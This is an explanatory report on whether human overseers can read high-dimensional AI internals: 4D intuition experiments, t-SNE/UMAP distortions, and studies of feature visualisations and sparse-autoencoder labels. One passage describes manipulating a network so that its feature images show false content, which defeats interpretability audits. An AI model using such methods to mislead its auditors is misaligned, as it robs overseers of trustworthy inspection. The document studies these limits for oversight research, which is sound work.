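One experiment tested a skill close to what an overseer needs, which is noticing when something is wrong. In *Expertise and Experience in VR-supported learning*, Collins, Regenbrecht and Langlotz (2021) showed people projections of hypercubes in virtual reality. Half the hypercubes were genuine and half were distorted into impossible forms. The participants were 22 experts, mostly staff and students from mathematics and physics departments, and 48 laypeople. They judged which hypercubes were genuine, then tried to rotate a hypercube to match a target, using a controller in each hand. They took both tests again after ten minutes of freely handling a hypercube.

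Before the ten minutes, the experts were not significantly better than the laypeople at either test. Of the hypercubes the experts accepted as genuine, 61% were genuine, compared with 57% for the laypeople. Afterwards, these figures rose to 74% and 64%, and the difference between the groups was significant. The experts also improved from 3.1 to 3.8 matched targets out of eight, while the laypeople stayed at about 2.9.

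Theoretical knowledge therefore seems to have helped people learn from handling the object, although it gave them little advantage at first. Some of the improvement may come from taking the tests twice, since Collins and colleagues had no group that repeated the tests without practice. About a quarter of the hypercubes that the trained experts accepted were still impossible. One participant described trying one axis after another to see which worked.

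In a smaller preliminary study by Collins and colleagues, people's sense of understanding grew faster than their skill. The 22 participants rated their agreement with the statement "I know what a hypercube is" on a seven-point scale, and the median rose from 1 to 6 after a short video. They then spent five minutes handling a hypercube, half with a headset and half with a stereoscopic screen. The screen group picked out genuine hypercubes significantly better than 11 people who had no preparation, but the headset group did not.

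Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in He and colleagues' experiments, where people were more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. But they were rating single judgements they had just made, not their general understanding.

### Learning abstract patterns through places

Spatial intuition can also help people with quantities that aren't spatial. In a series of online experiments, 558 people learned to sort sequences of four stimuli into three categories. The stimuli came from a four-by-four grid. For some people, the grid consisted of places on the screen where a star could appear. For others, it consisted of shapes that varied in two features, such as colour and spikiness, or of sounds that varied in two features, such as pitch and modulation. A sequence's category depended on its pattern of steps across the grid, such as up-right, left, down-right.

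The researchers then tested participants on rotated patterns without telling them whether their answers were right. A quarter turn changes the example into up-left, down, up-right. With places on the screen, 35 of the 41 people who weren't guessing recognised the rotated patterns within the same grid. None of the 38 did so with shapes, and none of the 26 with sounds. Those given shapes or sounds had learned the categories by following only one of the two features, which was enough for the original patterns but not for the rotated ones.

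New participants first practised the patterns with places and learned which place corresponded to which shape or sound. Then 36 of 40 recognised rotated patterns of shapes, and 29 of 37 recognised rotated patterns of sounds. Their training included some patterns rotated by a quarter turn, but this doesn't explain the result, because people who saw the same rotations and practised with shapes before sounds showed no such benefit. Learning the correspondence seems to have been decisive, since some people in a later experiment recognised rotated patterns after learning it, without having practised any patterns with places.

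This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain abstract quantities with pictures, but the grid had only two dimensions, so it could be shown on a screen without distortion. Even four points that are all the same distance apart cannot be drawn on a flat screen without distorting those distances.

### Beyond four dimensions

No published experiment appears to have tested people's spatial judgement in five or more dimensions. Ogmen and colleagues mention methods for displaying such spaces and think that people might learn to perceive them, but none of the experiments they review uses more than four dimensions.

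Success in four dimensions is weak evidence that people could succeed in many more, because a player can get most of the four-dimensional answer with three-dimensional skill alone. In an n-dimensional version of the pointing task, with one equally long stretch of corridor along each dimension, a player who handles three dimensions perfectly and ignores the rest would miss by the angle whose cosine is √(3/n). This is 30° in four dimensions, 57° in ten, 80° in 100 and 88° in 4,096, which is practically chance. The number of independent rotations, n(n − 1)/2, also grows, from three in three dimensions to six in four and about 8.4 million in 4,096.

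A good score also becomes less informative as dimensions are added. In 100 dimensions, a player who ignores one misses by less than 6°. An overseer who ignored one dimension would do well on nearly every test and still overlook an error in that dimension.

### Judging without feedback

In Aflalo and Graziano's mazes, players learned their score after every run. *The perception and learning of 4D object geometry in humans*, a master's thesis, reports a pilot experiment at Aalto University which suggests that such feedback can matter a lot. The experiment tested mental rotation with shapes built from several hypercubes. People saw flat images of two shapes and decided whether they were the same shape from different angles or mirror images. When the shapes kept changing and people received no feedback, they stayed close to chance. With immediate feedback, they did reliably better. Without feedback,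 they came close to a perfect score only when a single shape appeared throughout and became familiar.

The last result may reflect memory for the views of one object more than a general grasp of four dimensions. Feedback creates a similar problem. Ogmen and colleagues warn that it can teach people, even without their realising it, to use simple visual cues that happen to go with the right answer. An overseer who had learned such a cue would fail on new kinds of cases that lacked it.

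People can keep relying on flat geometry when they navigate a curved space. In *Human navigation in curved spaces*, Widdowson and Wang (2021) had people fly between planets in virtual reality, along two straight legs, and then point back to where they began. If someone flies 20 metres, turns 30° to the right and flies another 10 metres, the start is about 160° to the right in flat space, but about 105° to the right in the spherical space of this experiment. People pointed in the flat-space direction, even after they had time to explore how the curved space behaved.

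Knowing the theory may not help much either. *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment* tested 20 young adults on the surface of a virtual sphere and found a strong bias towards flat geometry, including among those who had studied other geometries. The participants still navigated reasonably well, possibly by joining small, nearly flat maps. Similarly, someone who knows the theorems about high-dimensional balls may still misjudge pictures of them.

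When an AI system makes a new claim about a high-dimensional object, overseers usually get no immediate feedback on whether they were right to accept it. One could train them on artificial cases with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. The experiments on shapes and sounds found such a carry-over in two dimensions, but none of these studies reports training people with feedback on many different four-dimensional objects and then testing them on new ones without feedback.

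Such training also requires a program that can compute the correct answers. If that program also works on the real case, the overseer can run it instead of relying on intuition. In Aflalo and Graziano's maze, for example, anyone can calculate the way back with a line of arithmetic. Trained spatial intuition would be most useful where no such program exists, but nobody can measure its accuracy there.

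## Experiments and audits on reading flattened maps of data

Most people who need to look at high-dimensional data have a program flatten it into a scatter plot, then take nearby dots to be similar and gaps to be boundaries. Besides PCA, the most popular methods are t-SNE and UMAP, which researchers use on cells, genomes, documents and the activations of language models. Both methods distort distances in ways that a reader cannot see from the plot.

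### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, is designed to keep each point close to its neighbours. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) sets out the method's calculation.

1. For each point i, the program gives every other point j a weight exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is their distance in the original space. It divides each weight by the total, which turns the weights into probabilities. Near neighbours get high probabilities and distant points get almost none.

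2. It adjusts σᵢ separately for each point until the probabilities cover a chosen effective number of neighbours. This number is the *perplexity*, and users often set it to 30.

3. It averages i's probability for j with j's probability for i, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs. Call the result for a pair p.

4. It places the points on the page and calculates a second set of probabilities, q, from their distances there. A pair at distance r on the page gets a q proportional to 1/(1 + r²).

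5. It moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets, which is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all pairs. It stops when small steps no longer help. Other arrangements may be better, so different starting positions can produce different maps.

UMAP, published in 2018, starts from a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. Linked points attract each other on the page, and all points repel each other. De Bodt and colleagues explain that t-SNE can also be understood as a balance of attraction and repulsion, and that UMAP's stronger attraction produces tighter, more distinct clusters.

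Near neighbours mostly stay together in a t-SNE map because the method heavily penalizes separating them, which makes q small where p is large. Distances between clusters have little effect on the map. If σ is 1, a point 6 away gets a weight of about 10⁻⁸ and a point 12 away about 10⁻³¹, and the program treats both as practically zero. The map also loses the size and density of clusters. If a cluster far from everything else doubles in size, the program doubles σ for its points and gets the same probabilities as before.

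### Two clusters from a nearly regular tetrahedron

Four points A, B, C and D are placed so that A and B are 1 apart, C and D are 1 apart, and the other four distances are all 1.01. They form a tetrahedron so close to regular that nobody holding a model of it would notice that the points form two pairs.

t-SNE, run with a perplexity of 2, starts from the squared distances between points. From A, these are 1 to B and 1.0201 to C and D. Dividing the three weights by their total cancels their common factor, so only the difference of 0.0201 matters. The program shrinks σ to about 0.072, where this difference is large enough to give a perplexity of 2. B then gets 77.3% of A's weight, and C and D get 11.35% each, a ratio of 6.81. The other points divide their weight in the same way, with the largest share going to their own partners.

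On the page, two points in the same place get a value of 1/(1 + 0) = 1, and two points 2.41 apart get 1/(1 + 5.81), which is 6.81 times smaller. The program can therefore match every probability exactly by putting A on top of B and C on top of D, and placing the two pairs 2.41 apart. No map can do better than an exact match, so the best possible map of this tetrahedron is two widely separated dots. The best map would be the same if the members of each pair were a centimetre apart and the pairs were a kilometre apart.

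Bergam and colleagues prove that every map t-SNE can produce, however clear its clusters, can also come from points that are almost equally far from one another. This is because adding the same constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the map unchanged. A t-SNE map alone therefore cannot establish that clusters in the data are well separated.

They also tried this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. They constructed an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters and got essentially the same t-SNE map. UMAP doesn't have exactly the same property, but its maps of the two datasets also looked alike, apart from where the clusters were placed. The impostor kept the order of the distances, so the map exaggerated a faint pattern that was already in the data.

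Near-equidistant data, which are common in high dimensions, create another weakness. In the cloud of random points described earlier, the points are all closer to the centre than to one another, so a new point at the centre would be the nearest neighbour of practically all of them. When Bergam and colleagues added one such point to 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while a PCA plot hardly changed.

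### Running the program again

An obvious precaution is to make the map several times and trust only what stays the same. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) published more than a million projections of well-known datasets. To test how much maps vary, they ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times each for those with fewer than 100,000 points and 100 or 10 times for larger ones. They then aligned the maps and measured how far the points had moved.

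The amount of movement varied greatly between datasets. For one artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts with identical settings could reach different answers. Taking the median position of each point over many runs recovered the clusters in the original data.

However, a pattern's stability across runs was a poor sign that it was real. Nylund and colleagues also mapped points drawn from a single three-dimensional bell curve, which is densest in the middle and thins out evenly. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run, and both showed dense and sparse patches that came from noise in the sample. An analyst who reran the program to check the map would have become more confident in a false pattern.

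In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) drew 100 points from a single bell curve in three correlated variables, and UMAP split them into separate groups. A rerun gave a different map. This need not conflict with Nylund and colleagues' finding, because Irizarry's code draws 100 new points for the rerun, whereas they mapped the same points again. Changing the random seed tests only the program's own randomness, so finding out whether a pattern belongs to the population or to the sample requires changing the data.

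Nylund and colleagues added a little random noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on standard measures of map quality, while larger amounts damaged the local neighbourhoods. They also designed five ways to display the variation, such as drawing an ellipse around each point to show how far it moves. They haven't tested whether these displays help readers avoid mistakes.

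### The map of American volunteers' genomes

*Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (February 2024) described the genomes of 245,388 volunteers in the United States. One figure was a UMAP plot coloured by the volunteers' self-described race and ethnicity. It seemed to show distinct islands, many of them mostly one colour.

Geneticists objected within days. *'All of Us' genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race* (Kozlov, 2024) quotes Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who feared that many people would take such figures as support for the view that race and ethnicity align closely with genetics. Alexander Bick, a co-author of the genome paper, conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal" but defended the analysis. According to Topos Institute's *Understanding UMAP* (2024), people circulated a UMAP figure online to support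 claims about "genetic racial groups".

Nylund and colleagues call the well-defined clusters an artefact of UMAP, and complain that the plot did not show how uncertain it was. They are right about the gaps between clusters, but the map also reflects real differences in ancestry. Irizarry distinguished the artificial gaps from the real differences by repeating the analysis on a public dataset of African Americans, Puerto Ricans, and people from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. UMAP put most African Americans in one cluster and most Puerto Ricans in another, with a few of each in the "wrong" one. In a PCA plot of the same data, the European and Nigerian groups were clearly separate, but the two American groups were spread out between them without a clear break.

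UMAP's method explains the difference. Someone with one European and one West African parent is about equally far from both populations. A PCA plot can show this by placing the person halfway between the two, but UMAP uses only the person's nearest neighbours and pulls the person towards them. De Bodt and colleagues observed the same problem in their own genome maps, where a child of parents from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

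A later analysis, *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program*, examined 230,016 unrelated genomes from the same programme with classical methods and found gradients within the racial and ethnic groups instead of discrete clusters. The original figure had included a panel showing each person's estimated mixture of ancestries, which the map hides, but the map's islands attracted most of the attention.

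### How often researchers misread the maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) is based on a close reading of 71 papers: 20 in biology, 20 in chemistry, 17 in business and 14 in physics. All were from the previous five years and had more than five citations. Their datasets ranged from seven points to over twenty million, and most of the papers used PCA.

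The authors compared several clusters in 65% of the papers, interpreted whole regions or axes of the plot in 48%, and discussed a single point in only 13%. They most often used the plots to confirm something they already expected. One team, for example, tested honey with an electronic "tongue" and took the separation of flower types in a PCA plot as confirmation that the instrument worked.

Cashman and colleagues found four kinds of error:

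- choosing a method that doesn't suit the task, especially PCA for finding clusters
- drawing the plot misleadingly, for instance with gridlines or labelled axes on a UMAP map, whose axes have no meaning
- reading distances between clusters from a map that doesn't preserve them
- running statistical tests on the flattened data

The audit describes misinterpretation as common but doesn't count how many papers made each error, so it provides no error rate. The errors also differ in seriousness. PCA can make separate clusters overlap, but it never places two points further apart than they are in the original data, so a gap between points in a PCA plot is real. Someone who uses PCA to look for clusters is therefore more likely to miss a real cluster than to see a false one.

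*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers about systems for exploring data visually. T-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31. In 44% of the papers, the authors gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues considered t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances, density or how well separated known classes are. By this standard, UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use among the four main methods. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides to reading t-SNE and UMAP maps appeared in 2016 and 2019.

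Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps. Several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", because reviewers rarely question them. These findings show that researchers often use the maps for unsuitable tasks, but neither audit reanalysed the original data, so we don't know how often the researchers' conclusions were wrong. The two audits also share an author, Hyeon Jeon, so their judgements of what counts as misuse aren't fully independent.

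### How well people read the plots

De Bodt and colleagues note that user studies of flattened maps are rare and call for larger ones. Jeon and colleagues rely heavily on a user study by Xia and colleagues, whose participants identified clusters and outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared distances between clusters more accurately with methods such as PCA. These results agree with the mechanism's predictions, but they only rank the methods, so the best method for a task may still not be good enough for checking a claim.

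The result for outliers conflicts with the work of Bergam and colleagues, who prove that no t-SNE map can show a point as extremely far from all the others. In their experiments, t-SNE usually drew distant outliers close to the other points or among them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. The results may conflict because they concern different kinds of outlier. T-SNE can show that a point doesn't belong to a nearby cluster, but other methods are better for finding extreme cases.

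People also tend to prefer the maps that exaggerate. De Bodt and colleagues summarise studies in which people favoured eye-catching maps, partly for their clear separation of classes, and tended to ignore what the method was mathematically designed to preserve. In another study, novices preferred gradual structures, while experts' preferences depended on the dataset. If researchers try several methods and publish the most striking map, readers will see more separation than the data contain.

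A third dimension reduces distortion but can leave much of it. Nine of the 71 papers in Cashman and colleagues' audit included three-dimensional plots. For 10,000 equidistant points, the earlier argument about discs on a page gave a minimum distortion of 99-fold, and the same argument with balls gives a minimum of 20-fold in three dimensions. Virtual reality doesn't change this limit, because a headset displays the same three coordinates. Moving their heads helped people judge hypercubes, so a headset may help them read those coordinates more accurately, but it cannot restore the ones that the projection removed.

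### Using maps to form hypotheses

De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as tools for exploration, comparable to a microscope. A scientist can notice something in a map that nobody thought to test for. De Bodt and colleagues used maps in their own work to find clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Maps can also reveal mislabelled samples, duplicates and differences between laboratory batches. The researchers add that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although they may distort data more because they force every point into a category.

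*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) supports this defence with a proof that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. The property that turned a tetrahedron into two dots can also be useful. Suppose two real clusters differ in a few measurements, and thousands of other measurements contain only noise. The noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so the points look almost equidistant. T-SNE ignores the added amount and shows the clusters. Bergam and colleagues confirmed this with two clusters in up to 4,000 dimensions. A 1% difference in distance may therefore be a measurement error or a real division buried in noise, and the map looks the same in both cases.

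Most recommended checks begin by making more maps with different seeds, settings and methods. If a cluster appears in only some of them, the analyst has reason to doubt it, but a false pattern can appear with every seed. Adding noise or leaving out some of the data is a harder test.

A measure of distortion helps if it captures the property being claimed. One common measure is the share of nearest neighbours that a map preserves. The map of the tetrahedron scores 100% on it, even though the map exaggerates the separation between the two pairs. The exaggeration shows up in the *silhouette score*. For each point, this is the average distance to points in the nearest other cluster minus the average distance to the other points in its own cluster, divided by the larger of the two. The two pairs score 1 on the map, the highest possible value, but only (1.01 − 1)/1.01, or about 0.01, in the original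 space. Noise also lowers the score, so a low score doesn't rule out real clusters.

De Bodt and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test every hypothesis independently and not to run further analysis on the flat map. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) also warns that UMAP does not guarantee a faithful map and that users should validate their findings by experiment. These tests need data that were not used to find the groups. If someone draws 100 numbers from one bell curve and splits them at the median, the means of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. A standard t-test will then show a highly significant difference (t ≈ 13), although all the numbers came from one group.

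One way to avoid this is to find the two groups in half of the points and draw a line through their centres in the original space. The analyst then projects the other half onto this line and plots a histogram. Two humps with a gap between them are good evidence of two separate groups, and a single hump suggests that the map split a continuum. Like a PCA plot, the histogram can't show a gap that isn't in the data.

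## Experiments on whether people can read a network's features

A flattened map shows thousands of activations at once but distorts the distances between them. To avoid this, researchers can study one feature at a time. They show a person inputs that strongly activate the feature, and the person tries to work out what the inputs have in common. This takes little spatial imagination, because the person looks at ordinary pictures or sentences instead of points in 4,096 dimensions. However, the feature has an activation value for every possible input, and the person sees only a handful of those inputs.

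### How researchers show a feature to a person

For a network that processes images, researchers can construct a picture that activates a feature as strongly as possible, a method called *feature visualisation*. A program starts with random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, changes all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats the last two steps many times. As Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, the result without further restrictions is a noisy image that people can't interpret. Researchers therefore suppress fine-grained patterns and shift or rotate the picture between steps, so the final picture depends partly on these choices.

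A simpler way is to show the real images or texts that activate the feature most. For text, a tool usually highlights the tokens where the feature is active.

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to study one by one, so researchers often have a language model write a label for each. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that most activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used this description to predict which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, and the rest were random passages that did not. The feature's *interpretability score* is the share of correct predictions, with guessing giving 0.5.

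### Predicting how a unit responds

Between 2020 and 2023, several teams tested how well people understand single units of image-recognition networks. A unit here is one channel of the network, and its activation is an average over the whole image.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict what activates units in Inception V1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. In the main experiment, ten people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when they had no reference images. They scored 82% with synthetic images and 92% with natural photographs, which the researchers had included as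 a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew such networks did not do significantly better than laypeople. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

When dog photographs are used to explain what a unit responds to, they may not show whether it responds to dogs' eyes or dogs' faces, because the two usually appear together. Supporters of feature visualisation hoped that synthetic images would isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and asked which copy activated the unit more.

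In total, 323 crowd workers and two experts completed over 12,000 trials. People who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time. Those who saw photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images were right 66% to 67% of the time. People without any reference images were still right 60% of the time, so more than half of the improvement over guessing required no explanation of the unit. They may have guessed that hiding the main object matters more than hiding the background. When Fel and colleagues piloted a later experiment, people without reference images got 83% right, because the square often covered only background. The researchers changed where they put the square before running the main test.

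That test compared the usual synthetic images with those from a new method, MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs and adjusts only the positions of the peaks. The researchers recruited 191 people, excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, and analysed the answers of the other 174. Seeing the usual images did not significantly improve people's answers compared with seeing no images. Images from two versions of MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 and 2.5, which would raise a person's accuracy from 60% without images to about 75% or 79%.

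The units in this test were easy to name because each stood for one of the network's output classes, such as broccoli or llamas. Nobody saw natural photographs as references, so the test can't establish whether the new images work better than photographs. Fel and colleagues also caution that an image may need to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on a spurious pattern. A method that produces only natural-looking images could therefore hide this kind of error from an overseer.

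Newer and larger networks were no easier to read. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task, choosing between two photographs, to test 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, far fewer than today's large models have. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, and no network was easier to interpret than Inception V1, the oldest.

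For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder by choosing test photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, while keeping the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it fell almost to chance. The activations tapered off smoothly, so the strongest images did not form a separate group. People had apparently learned to recognise the extreme cases without learning how the unit responds in general.

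### Two units with the same picture

Extreme cases can be uninformative because two units can share them and still respond very differently to other images. Suppose a unit has a maximum activation of 1, for a picture of a dog's face, and a minimum of 0, for a blank wall. One unit with these extremes might stay near 0 for all images except close copies of the dog picture, while another might stay near 1 for all images except close copies of the blank wall. A person who has seen only the two extreme pictures has to make the same prediction for both units. If the person predicts 0.3 for a photograph of a cat, the prediction is wrong by about 0.3 for one unit and 0.7 for the other. Any prediction is wrong by about half the range or more for at least one of them, so the person could do as well by always answering 0.5.

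*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. For any unit and any way of predicting its activations from the two extreme inputs, there is another unit with the same extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range. The result covers neural networks, including those trained to minimise errors on data. Among the kinds of function studied, the extremes guarantee accurate predictions only for constants and for linear functions of a single input, where the two ends determine every value in between.

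This worst-case result shows that a misleading twin could exist for every unit. But people's score of 82% with synthetic images suggests that such images are often informative about real units, at least for photographs at the extremes of activation. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also experimented on real networks.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature images. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy, and used it to switch units between two behaviours, so that a unit could respond to feathers in photographs while its feature image showed a doughnut. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they made 512 units produce nearly identical feature images without any loss of accuracy.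 An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on its feature images.

They then examined an unmodified Inception V1. For each class of object, they compared the activations that a synthetic image caused in each layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those caused by photographs of different classes. The two sets became more similar only in the last third.

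The network therefore processes synthetic images differently from photographs through much of its depth. The synthetic images may still describe the final unit correctly, and people do learn something from them. But the difference in processing supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use feature images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. Natural photographs avoid this difference but not the mathematical problem, because nine photographs don't show how the unit responds to all the others. The sharp drop in accuracy just below the top suggests that this matters in practice.

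### How much a random dictionary can achieve

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because of superposition. Many researchers therefore study the features of sparse autoencoders instead, hoping that each feature will represent one concept. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether the usual tests can detect such features by running the tests on autoencoders that they had prevented from learning properly.

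A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines which features from the dictionary are active and how strongly. In the main baseline, each dictionary direction started out random, and training could turn it by at most about 37° (a cosine of 0.8). The researchers trained these autoencoders and normal ones on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and compared their scores.

The average interpretability score was 0.87 for the baseline and 0.90 for the normal autoencoder. On a test of causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the normal autoencoder 0.72. In one such edit, the researchers replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

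However, the dictionary in this baseline could still learn a good deal. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts out nearly perpendicular to any given meaningful one, but turning it 37° towards that direction raises the cosine between them to about 0.6. The encoder could also learn when each feature should be active, which is all the interpretability score measures. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. When they instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

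Training therefore makes a difference, but the usual scores barely distinguish a normal dictionary from one forced to stay close to random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. To judge a feature's interpretability score of 0.9, an overseer needs to know what a deliberately handicapped autoencoder would have scored.

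### Labels that fit only some of the cases

In Llama-3.1-8B, one feature has the automatically written label "references to coffee". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that it responds to the token "coff", and so also to coffins. To confirm this, they gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it wrote "casket" instead. Similarly, a feature with a label about Morocco responded to other words containing "mor".

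A high interpretability score would not rule out such a mistake. If 2 of the 50 activating passages in the test are about coffins and the other 48 are about coffee, a language model that relies on the label will get the coffin passages wrong and still score 98%.

The label may be wrong rather than the feature, which could consistently detect a piece of a word. Another coffee feature, from a middle layer of the same model, behaved much as its label suggested. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when the researchers amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate possible failures, so the examples don't show how common those failures are.

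A feature can also fail to respond when it should. The usual score hardly tests for this, because the inactive passages are chosen at random. If a feature responds to only half of all mentions of coffee, few of the 50 random passages will contain a mention it misses, and the score will stay high. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model read 15 passages that activated a feature and write ten similar ones, then counted how many of the new passages activated it.

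Most features did well, but of 1,347 with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those to no more than a fifth. To check whether the language model had written unsuitable passages, people compared some of the new passages with the original examples, without knowing whether each one had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate it as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did.

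About 6% of the readable features therefore missed at least half of the cases they seemed to cover. Tian and colleagues give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature responds to only some of them, studying it shows how the model handles those, but an overseer may assume the model handles all harmful requests that way. They also found that average sensitivity declined as autoencoders grew, although larger autoencoders usually look more readable. One known cause is that a specific feature can replace a general one, so a feature for mathematics may not respond to algebra.

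### What recent users could do

In Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues' *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 16 people tried to understand two features of a sparse autoencoder for images. They described what each feature seemed to respond to, then predicted its activation in different parts of other images. Most recognised that one feature was about branches and the other about water, but predicting the activations was harder. The average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. A language model reached 0.66 and 0.88, although it was given written captions instead of the images.

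In six of the test images, the feature wasn't active. Only 7 of the 16 people recognised all or almost all of these cases, and they had generally written more detailed descriptions than the rest. With two features and 16 people, the survey is too small to establish how well people read such features in general, but it suggests that naming a feature correctly is much easier than predicting when it will be active. A language model may make better predictions, but the overseer then has to trust a second AI system.

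Chiaburu and colleagues also computed several standard measures of interpretability for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and dataset. Most measures agreed only weakly with one another, so a developer could make the same autoencoder look good or bad by choosing which measure to report.

In Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini's *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability used a tool to explore a network that sorts news articles by topic. The tool showed short snippets around the tokens where a feature was most active. Students complained that the snippets sometimes gave too little context to understand the feature. If they copied a snippet into the tool's test box, the activations might not match the original, because a feature can depend on words outside the snippet. Some features had no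 clear meaning. The students liked the tool overall, but Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether the students interpreted the features correctly.

### Rare cases and how to test for them

These results support the serious objection that a readable summary of a feature can mislead overseers in unusual cases, where oversight matters most. The summary comes from the feature's strongest or most typical examples. If the feature behaves differently in an unusual case, such as a dangerous request in unfamiliar wording, the summary will leave this out and the overseer will have no reason to suspect it. Ronge and colleagues argue that even a few easily found failures are a cause for concern in safety-critical uses. They want researchers to put less effort into making internal states readable and more into reliably predicting and controlling what models do.

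The autoencoder itself may also miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. The test was hard because an average of 20 features were active at once, and they interfere strongly in only 100 dimensions. Real features may be easier to separate, but nobody has a complete list of them to check against.

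Tests of real features also often leave out the rare ones. Tian and colleagues required each feature to activate on at least 15 passages from a sample of 2 million tokens and to respond to shortened versions of its own examples. These requirements excluded 79% of the features they drew from their largest autoencoder, so the encouraging result, which held for most features tested, applies only to the remaining fifth.

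Defenders reply that a label is a hypothesis, so people can test it instead of trusting their first impression. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the evidence for different claims. A label has weak support if it rests only on selected examples, better support if it predicts activations on new passages, and stronger support still if those passages include difficult cases that fit a rival label. For the coffee feature, "coffin" is such a case, and anyone who thinks of it can test it in seconds.

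Researchers also need interventions to show that a feature plays a part in the model's reasoning, and even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample that can be worked through with two numbers. Suppose the first number tracks a concept and is either 1 or −1, but has no effect on the answer. The second would affect the answer, but is normally always 0. The diagonal direction (1, 1) then seems to represent the concept, because the state's dot product with it equals the first number. Moving the state (1, 0) along the diagonal until the dot product changes from 1 to −1 gives (0, −1). The answer changes because the second number is no longer 0, although the model never used the second number to produce its answer before the edit.

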